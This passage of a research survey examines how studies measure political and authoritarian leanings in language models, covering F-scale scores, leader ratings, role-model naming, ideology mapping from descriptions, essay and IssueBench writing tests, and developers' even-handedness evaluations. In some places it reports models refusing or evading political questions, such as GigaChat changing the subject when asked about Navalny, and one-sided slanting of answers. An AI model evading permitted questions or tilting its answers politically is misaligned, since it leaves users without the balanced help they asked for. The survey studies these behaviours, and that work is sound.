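| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 2.83 | 33.7% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.59 | 3.01 | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.65 | 2.90 | 34.6% | 40.2% |
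| Grok 3 Beta | 2.73 | 2.88 | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.79 | 3.86 | 37.0% | 45.3% |

Fifteen of the 16 averages are below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin, which averaged 3.86, almost the same as the average of about 3.84 for people in the 1950s. Adding a neutral option hardly changed the scores of the three models that the team retested.

Every model scored higher in Mandarin. To test whether this could be chance, Piedrahita and colleagues counted how many statements each model rated higher in Mandarin and how many it rated lower, and compared the split with coin tosses. The difference was significant for Claude, Llama, Ministral and GPT-4o. (A column in their appendix marks Llama's difference as insignificant and Grok's as significant, but the p-values beside it, 0.00 and 0.45, show that those two labels are wrong.)

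The published examples give reason for some caution about which attitudes the higher Mandarin scores reflect. The statement closest to supporting rule by a strong leader puts devoted leaders above laws. Llama rated it 4.00 in both languages, and Claude's rating fell slightly in Mandarin, from 2.00 to 1.67. In Mandarin, Llama's rating of the statement about honour rose from 1.33 to 3.00, and Claude's rating of one about strict discipline for the young rose from 2.67 to 4.00. For these two models, the shift may have more to do with conventional attitudes to honour and discipline than with how a country should choose its government. Agreement with an F-scale statement also counts as authoritarian in every case, so a model that agrees more readily in Mandarin will score higher whatever its values.

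### Thirty-nine questions about each leader

For their second measure, the FavScore, Piedrahita and colleagues asked models 39 questions about the current leaders of 197 states. Seventeen concern personal traits, such as honesty or being a good communicator, ten concern policies, and the other 12 cover overall approval, feelings about the leader and the country's prospects. The team reviewed more than 300 survey questions and dropped those that plainly favoured one type of regime, such as questions on civil rights. None of the 39 mentions elections, courts or the press, so if a model rates democratic leaders higher, it must be because of what it associates with them.

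After rescaling, the four possible answers count as −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1. In English, Llama 4 Maverick gave authoritarian leaders an average score of 0.06 and democratic leaders an average of 0.21. A leader who received 23 approvals worth +1/3 and 16 disapprovals worth −1/3 would score (23 − 16) / (3 × 39), or 0.06. With 32 approvals and seven disapprovals, the score would be 0.21. The gap between the two groups is therefore equivalent to changing about nine of 39 answers from disapproval to approval, and even the average authoritarian leader received more approval than disapproval.

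In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher on average. They did so in Mandarin too, but usually by less. The overall picture is clearer after averaging the published scores over the eight models:

| | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mandarin | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Authoritarian leaders scored about 0.17 higher in Mandarin than in English, and democratic leaders scored 0.10 higher. More than half of the authoritarian leaders' gain could therefore come from a general tendency to answer more positively in Mandarin. Overall, the gap between the two groups narrowed by about 0.06, or between three and four answers out of 39, but for Gemini and Grok it was slightly wider in Mandarin.

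Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that English training text emphasises democratic ideas and that Mandarin output may reflect state-aligned material, or that translation blurs the differences. Bladon (2026) argues in *It's the humans, not the data* that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. The FavScore results fit either account.

Refusals complicate the comparison. Grok gave no valid answer to 68.5 per cent of the Mandarin questions, and Claude gave none to about a third of the questions in each language. Even when Claude picked an option in Mandarin, a judge model found that only 33 per cent of its explanations answered directly, while the rest hedged or declined. The models that refused most did so about equally often for both types of leader, so refusals probably didn't create the gap, but the remaining answers may not be typical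 of these two models.

The regime labels cause a different problem. They come from V-Dem, a research institute that classes both Ukraine and India as electoral autocracies. GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all placed Volodymyr Zelenskyy among their five best-rated leaders in English, and the scoring counts this as favour towards an authoritarian leader. But a high rating for the president of an invaded country is probably very weak evidence of a model's attitude to elections. DeepSeek's top five in English also included Narendra Modi, Xi Jinping and the president of the United Arab Emirates, so four of the five were labelled authoritarian, although on average the model clearly rated democratic leaders higher.

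Some ratings may reflect a lack of information about the leader. The five leaders whom Qwen rated lowest in Mandarin were Nicolás Maduro, Alexander Lukashenko, the rulers of Myanmar and Equatorial Guinea, and Duma Boko, who won an election in Botswana and took office in November 2024. Boko has little in common with the other four, and the model may have had almost no information about him. The FavScore does not test whether a model can identify the leader.

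### Who counts as a role model

The role-model question looks the least political of the three. The models had to name at least two or three people for each nationality. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each person was primarily a political figure and when they were active, matched them to V-Dem's record of the regime, and labelled them democratic or authoritarian.

For people who had governed, the judge was instructed to classify their government, using a checklist that included free elections, free expression and whether most adults could vote. For opponents and activists, it judged their philosophy. Taken literally, the checklist makes nearly every head of government before the twentieth century authoritarian, including George Washington, because most adults could not vote. Many countries honour such people as their founders, so a model that names them will seem more authoritarian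 than it would if the judge compared these leaders with their contemporaries.

The judge otherwise seems fairly dependable. Two people checked 100 of its labels, and each disputed four. Three other models relabelled a tenth of the data, and their labels matched the judge's well (a kappa of about 0.80). Their estimates of the authoritarian share of political figures ranged from 33 to 38 per cent, but their estimates of the share of figures who were political at all varied more, from 43 to 61 per cent.

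In English, 38.0 per cent of the role models were political figures, and 35.9 per cent of those figures were authoritarian, or about 14 per cent of all role models. In Mandarin, 45.3 per cent were political figures, and 42.0 per cent of those were authoritarian, or about 19 per cent of all role models. Roughly half of the increase arose because the AI models named more political figures in Mandarin, and the rest because a larger share of those figures were authoritarian. Claude named Castro, Gemini named Bashar al-Assad for Syria, and Qwen named Daniel Ortega for Nicaragua.

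These examples are startling, and nobody would want a homework helper to offer Assad as a role model. But the overall shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. About half of the sitting leaders with a regime label in the FavScore study head authoritarian regimes. A model that named the leader of every country would therefore have an authoritarian share of about 50 per cent, well above the 36 to 42 per cent that Piedrahita and colleagues found.

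For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2 per cent of the political role models that the AI models named were authoritarian. Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI models reflect the prevailing political system. A country that has never had a free election has no democratic heads of government to name, so the alternatives are mostly dissidents and independence leaders who never governed. The AI models did name some of these, since the remaining third of the political names were not authoritarian.

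### What "role model" means to a model

Piedrahita and colleagues noticed that models often treat "role model" as a term for anyone historically important. They tested this with alternative wordings for 20 countries, half of them democracies such as Canada and Norway and the rest mostly countries with a long authoritarian past. One version added a definition of a role model as a positive example, and another asked for famous people instead. The authoritarian share of the politicians was as follows:

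| Model and language | Role model, with definition | Role model, no definition | Famous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, English | 18.8% | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, Mandarin | 35.3% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, English | 26.7% | 30.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Mandarin | 66.7% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, English | 31.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 30.8% | 42.9% | 55.0% |
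| Average | 34.9% | 44.4% | 62.0% |

The definition lowered the share of authoritarian figures in five of the six cases but never came close to eliminating them, a result Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise. The last column is at least as important, because it provides an estimate of fame. In every case, asking for famous people produced more authoritarian politicians than asking for role models did. The models can evidently name many authoritarian figures whom they don't offer as role models, and they usually leave out more of them as the request for people worth imitating becomes more explicit.

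However, the percentages are based on very few names. The 18.8 per cent would be 3 out of 16 and the 69.2 per cent 9 out of 13, so a single politician can shift a figure by six to eight points. The direction of the effect is consistent enough to take seriously, but its size for any one model is too uncertain to rely on. DeepSeek's share for role models was 36 points below its share for famous people in English, but only about eight points below in Mandarin. If that difference held up over all 222 nationalities, it would be better evidence of a political difference between the languages than the raw role-model shares.

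### How the three measures line up

If all three measures captured the same authoritarian leaning, the models with high F-scale scores should also name more authoritarian role models and favour authoritarian leaders. Piedrahita and colleagues don't report these correlations, so the ones below are this report's calculations from their published averages. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures.

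| F-scale score compared with | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian share of political role models | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| Rating of authoritarian leaders | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Rating of democratic leaders | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Gap in favour of democratic leaders | 0.38 | −0.60 |

With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance is unlikely to explain it, so these correlations are only suggestive. The near-zero correlations with role models don't prove that the two measures capture different things. Seven of the eight English shares lie between 32.6 and 37.0 per cent, and most models named about 300 political figures, which gives each share a standard error of nearly three points. The order of the models on this measure is therefore largely noise, which makes it unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure.

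In English, models that agreed more with the F-scale approved more of authoritarian leaders, as expected, but they also approved more of democratic leaders, by about the same amount. If anything, they preferred democratic leaders slightly more strongly than the other models did. The simplest explanation is that some models agree and approve more readily than others, whatever the question. In Mandarin, models with higher F-scale scores had a smaller preference for democratic leaders, which is what a real authoritarian leaning would produce, but two of the eight Mandarin ratings, those from Claude and Grok, are unreliable because of the models' refusals.

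### Describing people instead of rating them

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) infer a model's opinion of a person from its description of that person, without asking for the opinion directly. They first give the model an ordinary user request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they show the same model its description, attribute it to "someone", and ask what the writer probably thinks of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In trials with 200 people, adding a question about morality often led to refusals, and attributing the text to an unnamed writer reduced them.

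In late 2024, the team ran the procedure with 19 models, which described 3,991 people in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supports. The team treats each combination of model and language, such as GPT-4o in French, as a separate respondent, which gives 77 respondents and 307,307 descriptions with ratings. The people come from Pantheon, a database of famous people from Wikipedia. All were born after 1850, either died after 1920 or are still alive, and have a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. Slightly more than half are politicians or military figures, but 1,087 have occupations with no obvious connection to politics, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

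This design handles a model's ignorance of a person better than the FavScore does. Another model compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary, and the team discarded about 14 per cent of the responses because the description didn't match or the model being tested had refused. One model, for instance, had confused a man called Dmitry Pavlov with the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. After further checks, 257,417 responses remained.

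Discarding refusals also removes some political behaviour from the analysis. When the team asked GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, to rate a description of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the model changed the subject. The team classed this response as "unknown" and excluded it, although it may be better evidence of the model's politics than many of the ratings the team kept.

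### From people to a map of ideologies

Buyl and colleagues linked the 3,991 people to political values by giving each person a set of ideology tags. They adapted the 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to classify the contents of party manifestos. Many of the tags form opposed pairs, such as support for and criticism of the European Union. The researchers used GPT-4 to assign the tags based on each person's English Wikipedia summary.

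The ratings run from 0 for "very negative" to 1 for "very positive". For each respondent, the team averaged the ratings of everyone with a given tag, which produces a table of 77 rows and 61 columns. They then adjusted the table so that neither a generally positive respondent nor a generally popular tag would stand out. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Average rating of people tagged with | Human rights | Centralisation |
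|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Respondent B | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Respondent B rates the human rights group 0.10 higher than A does and the centralisers 0.20 higher, so after the adjustment B appears relatively favourable to centralisation and A relatively favourable to human rights. The map can therefore show that one model leans further in some direction than another, but not that a model approves of centralisers in absolute terms. Buyl and colleagues intend this, since they reject the idea of a neutral point from which to measure bias.

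The team then used principal components analysis to map the 77 respondents along the two main directions in which they differ. The first explains 54.7 per cent of the variation, and Buyl and colleagues interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explains 11.3 per cent and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world. The map doesn't show the remaining third or so of the variation.

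Respondents in English, French and Spanish are mostly on the progressive side, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian are mostly on the conservative side. Google's Gemini is at the progressive end, while Jais and Silma, two models from the Gulf, are at the conservative end. The contrast is sharpest between Chinese models that answered in Chinese and American models that answered in English. The American group was much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group was much more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

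The title claims slightly more about creators than these results support. That last comparison changes both the developer's country and the language. Only two of the models come from Arab countries, and both are small. Within the United States, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Elon Musk's Grok than to Gemini, while Meta's were closer to Gemini, which is not what you would expect from the owners' public reputations. Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify causes, because the companies disclose too little about how they train their models.

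### Tags, judges and scales

Each step from a description to a place on the map can add errors. GPT-4 gave Snowden tags for human rights, democracy and criticism of the United States, but also one for a positive attitude to Russia, presumably because the summary mentions his Russian citizenship. A model that describes Snowden as a brave whistleblower will therefore appear slightly more favourable to people who view Russia positively. Many such errors will cancel out over thousands of people. But a person's single rating counts towards all of their tags, so the ratings for tags that GPT-4 tends to assign together will also rise and fall together. This overlap probably accounts for some of the first component's 54.7 per cent.

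*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) objects more generally to ideology labels from a model, arguing that researchers who want to measure models' biases shouldn't let a model define the categories. The study has four models judge encyclopedia articles on 1,394 politicians and relies instead on experts' ratings of the politicians' parties. Buyl and colleagues used the same tags for every respondent, so the tags can't have created a difference in how two models describe the same person. But the tags could attach the wrong political meaning to a real difference, and the team spot-checked them without validating them systematically.

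The other weakness is that every model rates its own writing. If Jais rates a description of a general "very positive", the description may be glowing, or it may be neutral and Jais may have rated it too favourably. Teuken, a small German model, used "very negative" unusually often, which seems to reflect how it rates more than a negative view of people. Buyl and colleagues considered using a single judge for all the texts, but that judge's leanings would have affected every score. They rejected having every model judge every text as too expensive and too complicated to analyse. Having several models rate even a few hundred descriptions would have shown how much of the difference comes from the writing and how much from the rating.

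The languages aren't on a common scale either. In a preprint with the same title, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) explain that ratings in Arabic and Chinese are more positive on average and those in Russian the least positive. They mention a similar pattern in surveys of people, where East Asian respondents more often give the socially desirable answer. Subtracting each language's average would remove these differences but distort the ratings of individuals. All the models rated Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from the Nazis, "very positive" whatever the language, so subtracting more from the Chinese ratings would create a false disagreement about him.

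The FavScore results also show generally more positive answers in Mandarin, although they come from a different task and mostly newer models. Two independent studies have therefore found that the language of the prompt matters, and that part of its effect is on how positively models answer in general. The languages still differ in the comparison by tags, which removes that general effect. This remaining difference is better evidence of a political shift than any raw increase in approval.

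### Candidates, campaigns and sentences

Elections offer a simpler test, because the model only has to choose between two people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues in which 76 per cent of 43 models leaned towards the Democratic side in that year's American presidential race. But a single race can't separate a preference for a party from a preference for a person. A model might prefer Kamala Harris for her tax policies, or because its training text contains so much criticism of Donald Trump's conduct in office, criticism that many conservatives share. A researcher would need to test many races, including some in which the conservative candidate had the better personal reputation.

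*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) looks at how models respond when users announce a plan. When a user said they were thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, GPT-4o began with "That's great!" For Trump, it called campaigning a significant decision that could be rewarding and challenging. Peterson offers these replies only as illustrations, since they vary from run to run. The method is indirect and close to ordinary use, because the user doesn't ask the model to evaluate the candidate.

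Peterson's results also suggest that differences in warmth don't always reflect ideology. In a larger experiment with news sources, a source's trustworthiness influenced models' praise more than its ideology did, although the models had at first seemed biased against the right. The same could be true of politicians. A model that rates honest leaders highly will rank regimes whose leaders are more honest above the others, even if its ratings don't depend on how leaders come to power.

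Peterson found no evidence that models favour leaders from their developer's own country. This is compatible with Buyl and colleagues' apparently contrary findings. A Chinese model can describe Hong Kong's democrats less favourably than an American one does without responding any more favourably to users' plans to support Chinese politicians. Much of the contrast that Buyl and colleagues found may also come from the language of the prompt.

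Another approach is to describe different politicians in the same words. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models label the sentiment that a sentence expresses towards a person it names. One sentence calls Angela Merkel the cork in the bottle that holds back tensions and populist powers in Europe. If Marine Le Pen's name replaces Merkel's, the sentence is just as complimentary, so a less positive label must be due to the name. But the name could change the label without political bias, because a reader who knows that Le Pen is a populist might take the sentence as sarcasm.

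### Separating knowledge from approval

The wording experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues shows how to approach the problem of fame, though they use it only as a check. A researcher could ask a model to name a country's most famous politicians, the ones its citizens admire, and the ones a young person there should imitate. The first two questions call for knowledge and the third for a judgement. If 67 per cent of the names given in answer to each question are authoritarians, the answers reflect the model's knowledge of the country. If the share falls to 30 per cent for the third question, the answers show disapproval of many of the people the model listed as famous or popular, and the 30 per cent figure alone would have been misleading.

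A statistical version would start with a list of each country's politicians and estimate what makes a model name one of them:

log-odds(named) = *country* + *b* × *fame* + *c* × *authoritarian*

The country term absorbs national history, so a country that has only ever had autocrats no longer counts against the model. The coefficient *b* measures the pull of fame, and *c* measures what is left once fame is equal. If *c* were −0.7, an authoritarian politician would have about half the odds of a democratic one who was equally famous. Buyl and colleagues already have a usable measure of fame, which they developed to choose their list of people:

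ln(*L*) + ln(*v*) − ln(*CV*)

Here *L* is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, *v* is the number of page views outside the English edition, and *CV* measures how unevenly those views are spread over time, so that someone who was in the news for a week doesn't count as lastingly famous. Fame on Wikipedia should be closely related to fame in a model's training text, though the two aren't the same. Some confounding would remain, because *c* would also reflect differences in honesty, prosperity or international reputation between the two groups of politicians.

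A model's prediction of public opinion can be an unreliable baseline for judging its own ratings of leaders. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), models predicted the poll ratings of the two main candidates during the 2024 American campaign. Many overestimated Harris's favourability by more than 20 or 30 percentage points. For Trump, the errors were much smaller and went in both directions, depending on the poll. A researcher who compared such a prediction with the model's own rating of Harris might find no difference and conclude that the model was merely reporting public opinion, when it had greatly overestimated her popularity. Researchers can first check the prediction against real polls in countries that have reliable ones. Many authoritarian countries don't, although polls would be most useful there for interpreting answers to the role-model question.

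## Essays, scenarios and role-play

People ask chatbots to write something or talk through a situation much more often than they ask them to rate a head of state. Researchers can give a model these more common kinds of task and score the political content of its responses. Buyl and colleagues partly did this when they had models describe famous people. The methods in this section apply the idea to policies and principles.

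### From a proposition to an essay

In PRISM, the essay method of Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, the model writes an essay about each proposition in a questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test. An assessor rates each essay as if it were an answer to the questionnaire, and the ratings together give the model's position on the questionnaire's chart. The researcher does this first without assigning the model a role, to find its default position, and then once for each role.

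Twenty-one models wrote essays on 62 propositions, once with no role and once in each of eight politically extreme roles, for a total of 11,718 essays. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated them all, and its ratings agreed with human labels on 88.6 per cent of a sample. The essays written without a role placed most models on the economic left and the liberal side of the social axis, as direct questioning had. Across the models, scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.83 on the economic axis but only 0.56 on the social one.

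Asking for essays instead of direct answers cut refusals from 13 per cent to 1 per cent. It didn't make the models less neutral on average. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi give the average share of neutral results as 9 per cent for direct questions and 6 per cent for essays, but their figures for the individual models average about 10 per cent for essays. Claude 2.1 refused 83 per cent of the direct questions but wrote an essay nearly every time, and 52 per cent of its essays were neutral. GPT-4 was neutral or refused on 63 per cent of the direct questions but took a side in 96 per cent of its essays.

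Azzopardi and Moshfeghi conclude that essays give a more accurate estimate of a model's leanings. The estimate is certainly more complete, because the researcher has a rating for nearly every proposition. Its accuracy is harder to establish, because there is no independent record of GPT-4's position to compare with the two results.

### How far a model will go

The 2025 follow-up, *POW*, concentrates on the roles. It borrows the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Each extreme role yields a point on the Compass, and the points enclose an area, which Azzopardi and Moshfeghi express as a percentage of the whole chart. They tested 27 models, including these:

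| Model | Default position (economic, social) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | (0.4, 2.4) | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | (−1.4, 1.2) | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 | (−2.0, −1.2) | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 | (−6.4, −4.7) | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | (−0.4, −3.2) | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | (−6.2, −6.3) | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | (−5.1, −5.1) | 67.5% |

Eight of the 27 models covered more than half of the chart. Newer models tended to have default positions further to the left and to cover more of the chart, so a model's default position and its range are separate properties. Llama 2 starts closer to the centre than Llama 4 but hardly moves when someone assigns it a role.

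Few models argued for strongly authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal, even when the role called for them. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi find this worrying for open debate. A developer might want a model to be reluctant to argue for dictatorship, but that wouldn't explain why so few models combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. The earlier study suggests that models may fail to separate the two axes and treat anyone on the economic right as authoritarian. A small area could therefore reflect either a refusal to express a view or a poor imitation of the person the role describes.

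Roles without any political content also affected the politics of the essays. When Azzopardi and Moshfeghi told models to be "intelligent" or "fair", most wrote left-liberal essays. When told to be "unintelligent" or "unfair", some models moved towards the authoritarian right and others further to the left. Businesses often begin a chatbot's instructions with flattering descriptions like these, and may not expect them to influence the politics of its output.

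### Two and a half million writing requests

A PRISM essay still begins with a test-maker's sentence. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took both the topics and the wording of its requests from real conversations. The team began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chat logs. Filters for language and subject left 408,100, and GPT-4 identified 32,100 of those as political. The team then grouped similar messages, removed spam and other unusable groups, and drew one issue from each of the 212 groups that remained.

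About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four annotators replaced the topic of each message with a blank and removed other details specific to the issue, as well as wording that might favour a side. They kept everything else, including the spelling, so a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" with the topic left blank. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), and combining every version with every template gives 2,490,576 prompts.

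Röttger and colleagues ran eight models from late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B rated every response on a scale from 1 (only in favour) to 5 (only against). Ratings of 2 (mostly in favour) and 4 (mostly against) were for texts that took a clear position but briefly mentioned the other side. On 500 hand-labelled texts, Llama's macro F1, an accuracy score that weights every category equally, was 0.77 out of 1. The score rose to 0.88 when the team merged "only" with "mostly" on each side, and Llama almost never misclassified a text in favour as one against.

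The team looked for two kinds of bias. The first is a default stance, which a model has on an issue if at least half of its texts take the same position when the prompt doesn't specify one. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and for or against on the other 111. Some of those 111 stances are uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

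The other kind of bias, a distorted stance, appears when a model doesn't write what the user asked for, and it was less common. GPT-4o mini mostly complied when asked for positive texts on 167 issues and for negative texts on 197, though it often added an unrequested caveat. The stronger its default in favour of something, the less likely it was to write a wholly negative text about it.

All eight models had similar defaults, with the clearest exceptions on two issues about China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B usually wrote favourably about China's political system and was often neutral about its internet restrictions, while the American models were more negative. Anyone studying attitudes to authoritarian government would learn more from these two issues than from the average over all 212.

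Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 of the issues, using yes-or-no answers from a political website. For each issue, they subtracted the share of texts against it from the share in favour, and did the same with the voters' answers, which gave scores from −1 to +1. The models' scores differed from those of Democratic voters by about 0.3 on average, and from those of Republicans by 0.8. The models also seemed more extreme than voters of either party on half of the issues, partly because the comparison was between one writer and millions of people. A single Democrat who opposed the death penalty and wrote 1,000 essays about it would score close to −1, although Democrats as a group are almost evenly divided.

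A similar test in Sweden placed most models in the middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues before that year's parliamentary election, then compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. No party benefited consistently. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok differed sharply from the rest on migration, crime and gender. The models were newer than those in the American test and the parties were different, so the Swedish result doesn't refute the American one. A model that writes neutrally about most issues will also score near the middle of almost any party system.

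### When the blank isn't neutral

Some of the neutral issues in IssueBench sound favourable. It would be hard to write an essay against "helping the homeless", whatever one thinks of particular housing policies. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested in August 2026 whether this way of building prompts distorts the results. The study covers immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI and three international conflicts. It includes writing tasks, requests for information and requests for the model's opinion.

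Chalkidis built 2,700 prompts from templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700, using real messages as examples. Three people then ranked sets of one real, one templated and one model-written prompt by how likely a real user was to have typed each one. They rated the templated prompts least likely, with a mean rank of 1.53, compared with 1.25 for the real prompts and 1.26 for the model-written ones. Language models doing the same ranking singled out the templated prompts even more clearly. A model under test might therefore recognise templated prompts as artificial, but Chalkidis did not examine whether this would change its answers.

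GPT-5.4 mini then answered both sets, and three judge models rated its responses from −2 (fully on one side) to +2 (fully on the other). On prompts meant to be neutral, its responses were on average 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. For information about climate change, where negative scores favour urgent action, the templates scored −1.63 and the model-written prompts −0.39. The templates asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which can easily suggest that a response is necessary. The conflict prompts mentioned "the Russian invasion", and the answers leaned towards Ukraine.

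Climate change and Ukraine account for about 85 per cent of the difference. On the other four topics, the neutral templates produced scores only about 0.09 from neutral, so the problem lies with particular phrases rather than templates in general. Chalkidis wrote these phrases for the study, and they are clumsier than most of IssueBench's, which are often just the name of the issue. They show that a phrase can create an apparent lean of more than a point, but not how many of IssueBench's 212 issues have this defect.

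It is also unclear which set of prompts gives the right answer. Chalkidis had too few real prompts to run a third comparison. The model-written ones look realistic, but Claude wrote the neutral ones to be even-handed, and an unusually balanced question may make the answer more balanced than usual. Real users who ask about climate change without taking a side probably word their questions in many ways, some of them loaded.

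With both sets, GPT-5.4 mini moved towards the user's view outside writing tasks much more readily when the user took some sides than others. With the model-written requests for information about Ukraine, it scored 1.15 in Ukraine's favour when the user sympathised with Ukraine and only 0.10 in Ukraine's favour when the user sympathised with Russia. In writing tasks it generally produced the slanted text the user requested. Chalkidis therefore regards those tasks mostly as a test of obedience, which is fair for one-sided requests but not for neutral ones, because they don't ask the model to take a side.

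### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests that use open-ended requests. These tests check whether a model treats the left and the right alike, rather than placing it on a scale between them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. On the American border, for example, the neutral version asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angriest conservative version calls immigration an invasion. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

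- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to
- refusing without a good reason

It then gives the response an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and angry liberal questions produced more than angry conservative ones. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, which is a reason to treat the improvement with some caution. OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one response in 100 concerned politics, the same estimate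 would allow bias in up to 1 per cent of those.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with one request from each side of an issue. Some ask for persuasive essays or funny stories, and others ask what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair for even-handedness. A model that defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points would score poorly. The grader also records refusals and whether a response acknowledges opposing views.

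Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The conditions weren't equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can change the results noticeably.

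Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes results without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, against 94.9 for Mythos 5, mainly because it treated requests for funny stories and for persuasion more equally. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent.

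According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic announced in October that three models in its 5.5 series had scored 99 per cent for even-handedness. The site tested two of them with different prompts and an outside judge, and found 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts even-handed. That fits Anthropic's figure, but 34 out of 36 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82 to 98 per cent.

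Scores this high leave little room to tell new models apart. Anthropic also rewards Claude during training for discussing politics impartially, so the rise may show that this training works on the kinds of requests tested, but not much about other tasks. A model with a perfect score could still have a political lean. It could write equally good essays for and against gun control when asked for each, but argue for gun control whenever the user doesn't specify a side. In IssueBench's terms, the paired test mostly detects distorted stances and misses default ones. Grok 4's high score in Anthropic's test is therefore compatible with Grok's unusual texts in the Swedish study, and would be even if both had tested the same version.

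### Writing a vignette from a survey item

Essays show which arguments a model produces. To learn what it would decide, a researcher can turn a survey item into a vignette, starting by identifying the trade-off in the item. The strong-leader item, for example, sets quick and decisive government against the consent of elected representatives. The vignette has to describe a situation in which these two conflict, preferably without words such as "authoritarian" that would reveal its purpose. The possible actions should range from one end of the trade-off to the other, and people who haven't seen the original item should be able to put them in order.

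Any situation also adds details that the survey item doesn't have. The flood-relief vignette in the first section includes an emergency, a prime minister and a plan that might be good or bad. A researcher can deal with these by varying them systematically. Two kinds of occasion (a flood or a routine budget), two governing parties (left or right) and two levels of public support for the plan make eight versions of the same decision.

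Suppose a model recommends the decree in 45 per cent of runs. If it does so in 80 per cent of the flood versions and 10 per cent of the budget versions, it is making an exception for emergencies, as many constitutions do. If the figures are 70 per cent under a left-wing government and 20 per cent under a right-wing one, its support for bypassing parliament depends on the government's politics. Both patterns average 45 per cent, and a single vignette would reveal neither. Einwiller and colleagues use ten scenarios per statement to guard against reliance on one story, but using varied scenarios doesn't by itself show which detail changed the answer.

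### Raising the pressure over four stages

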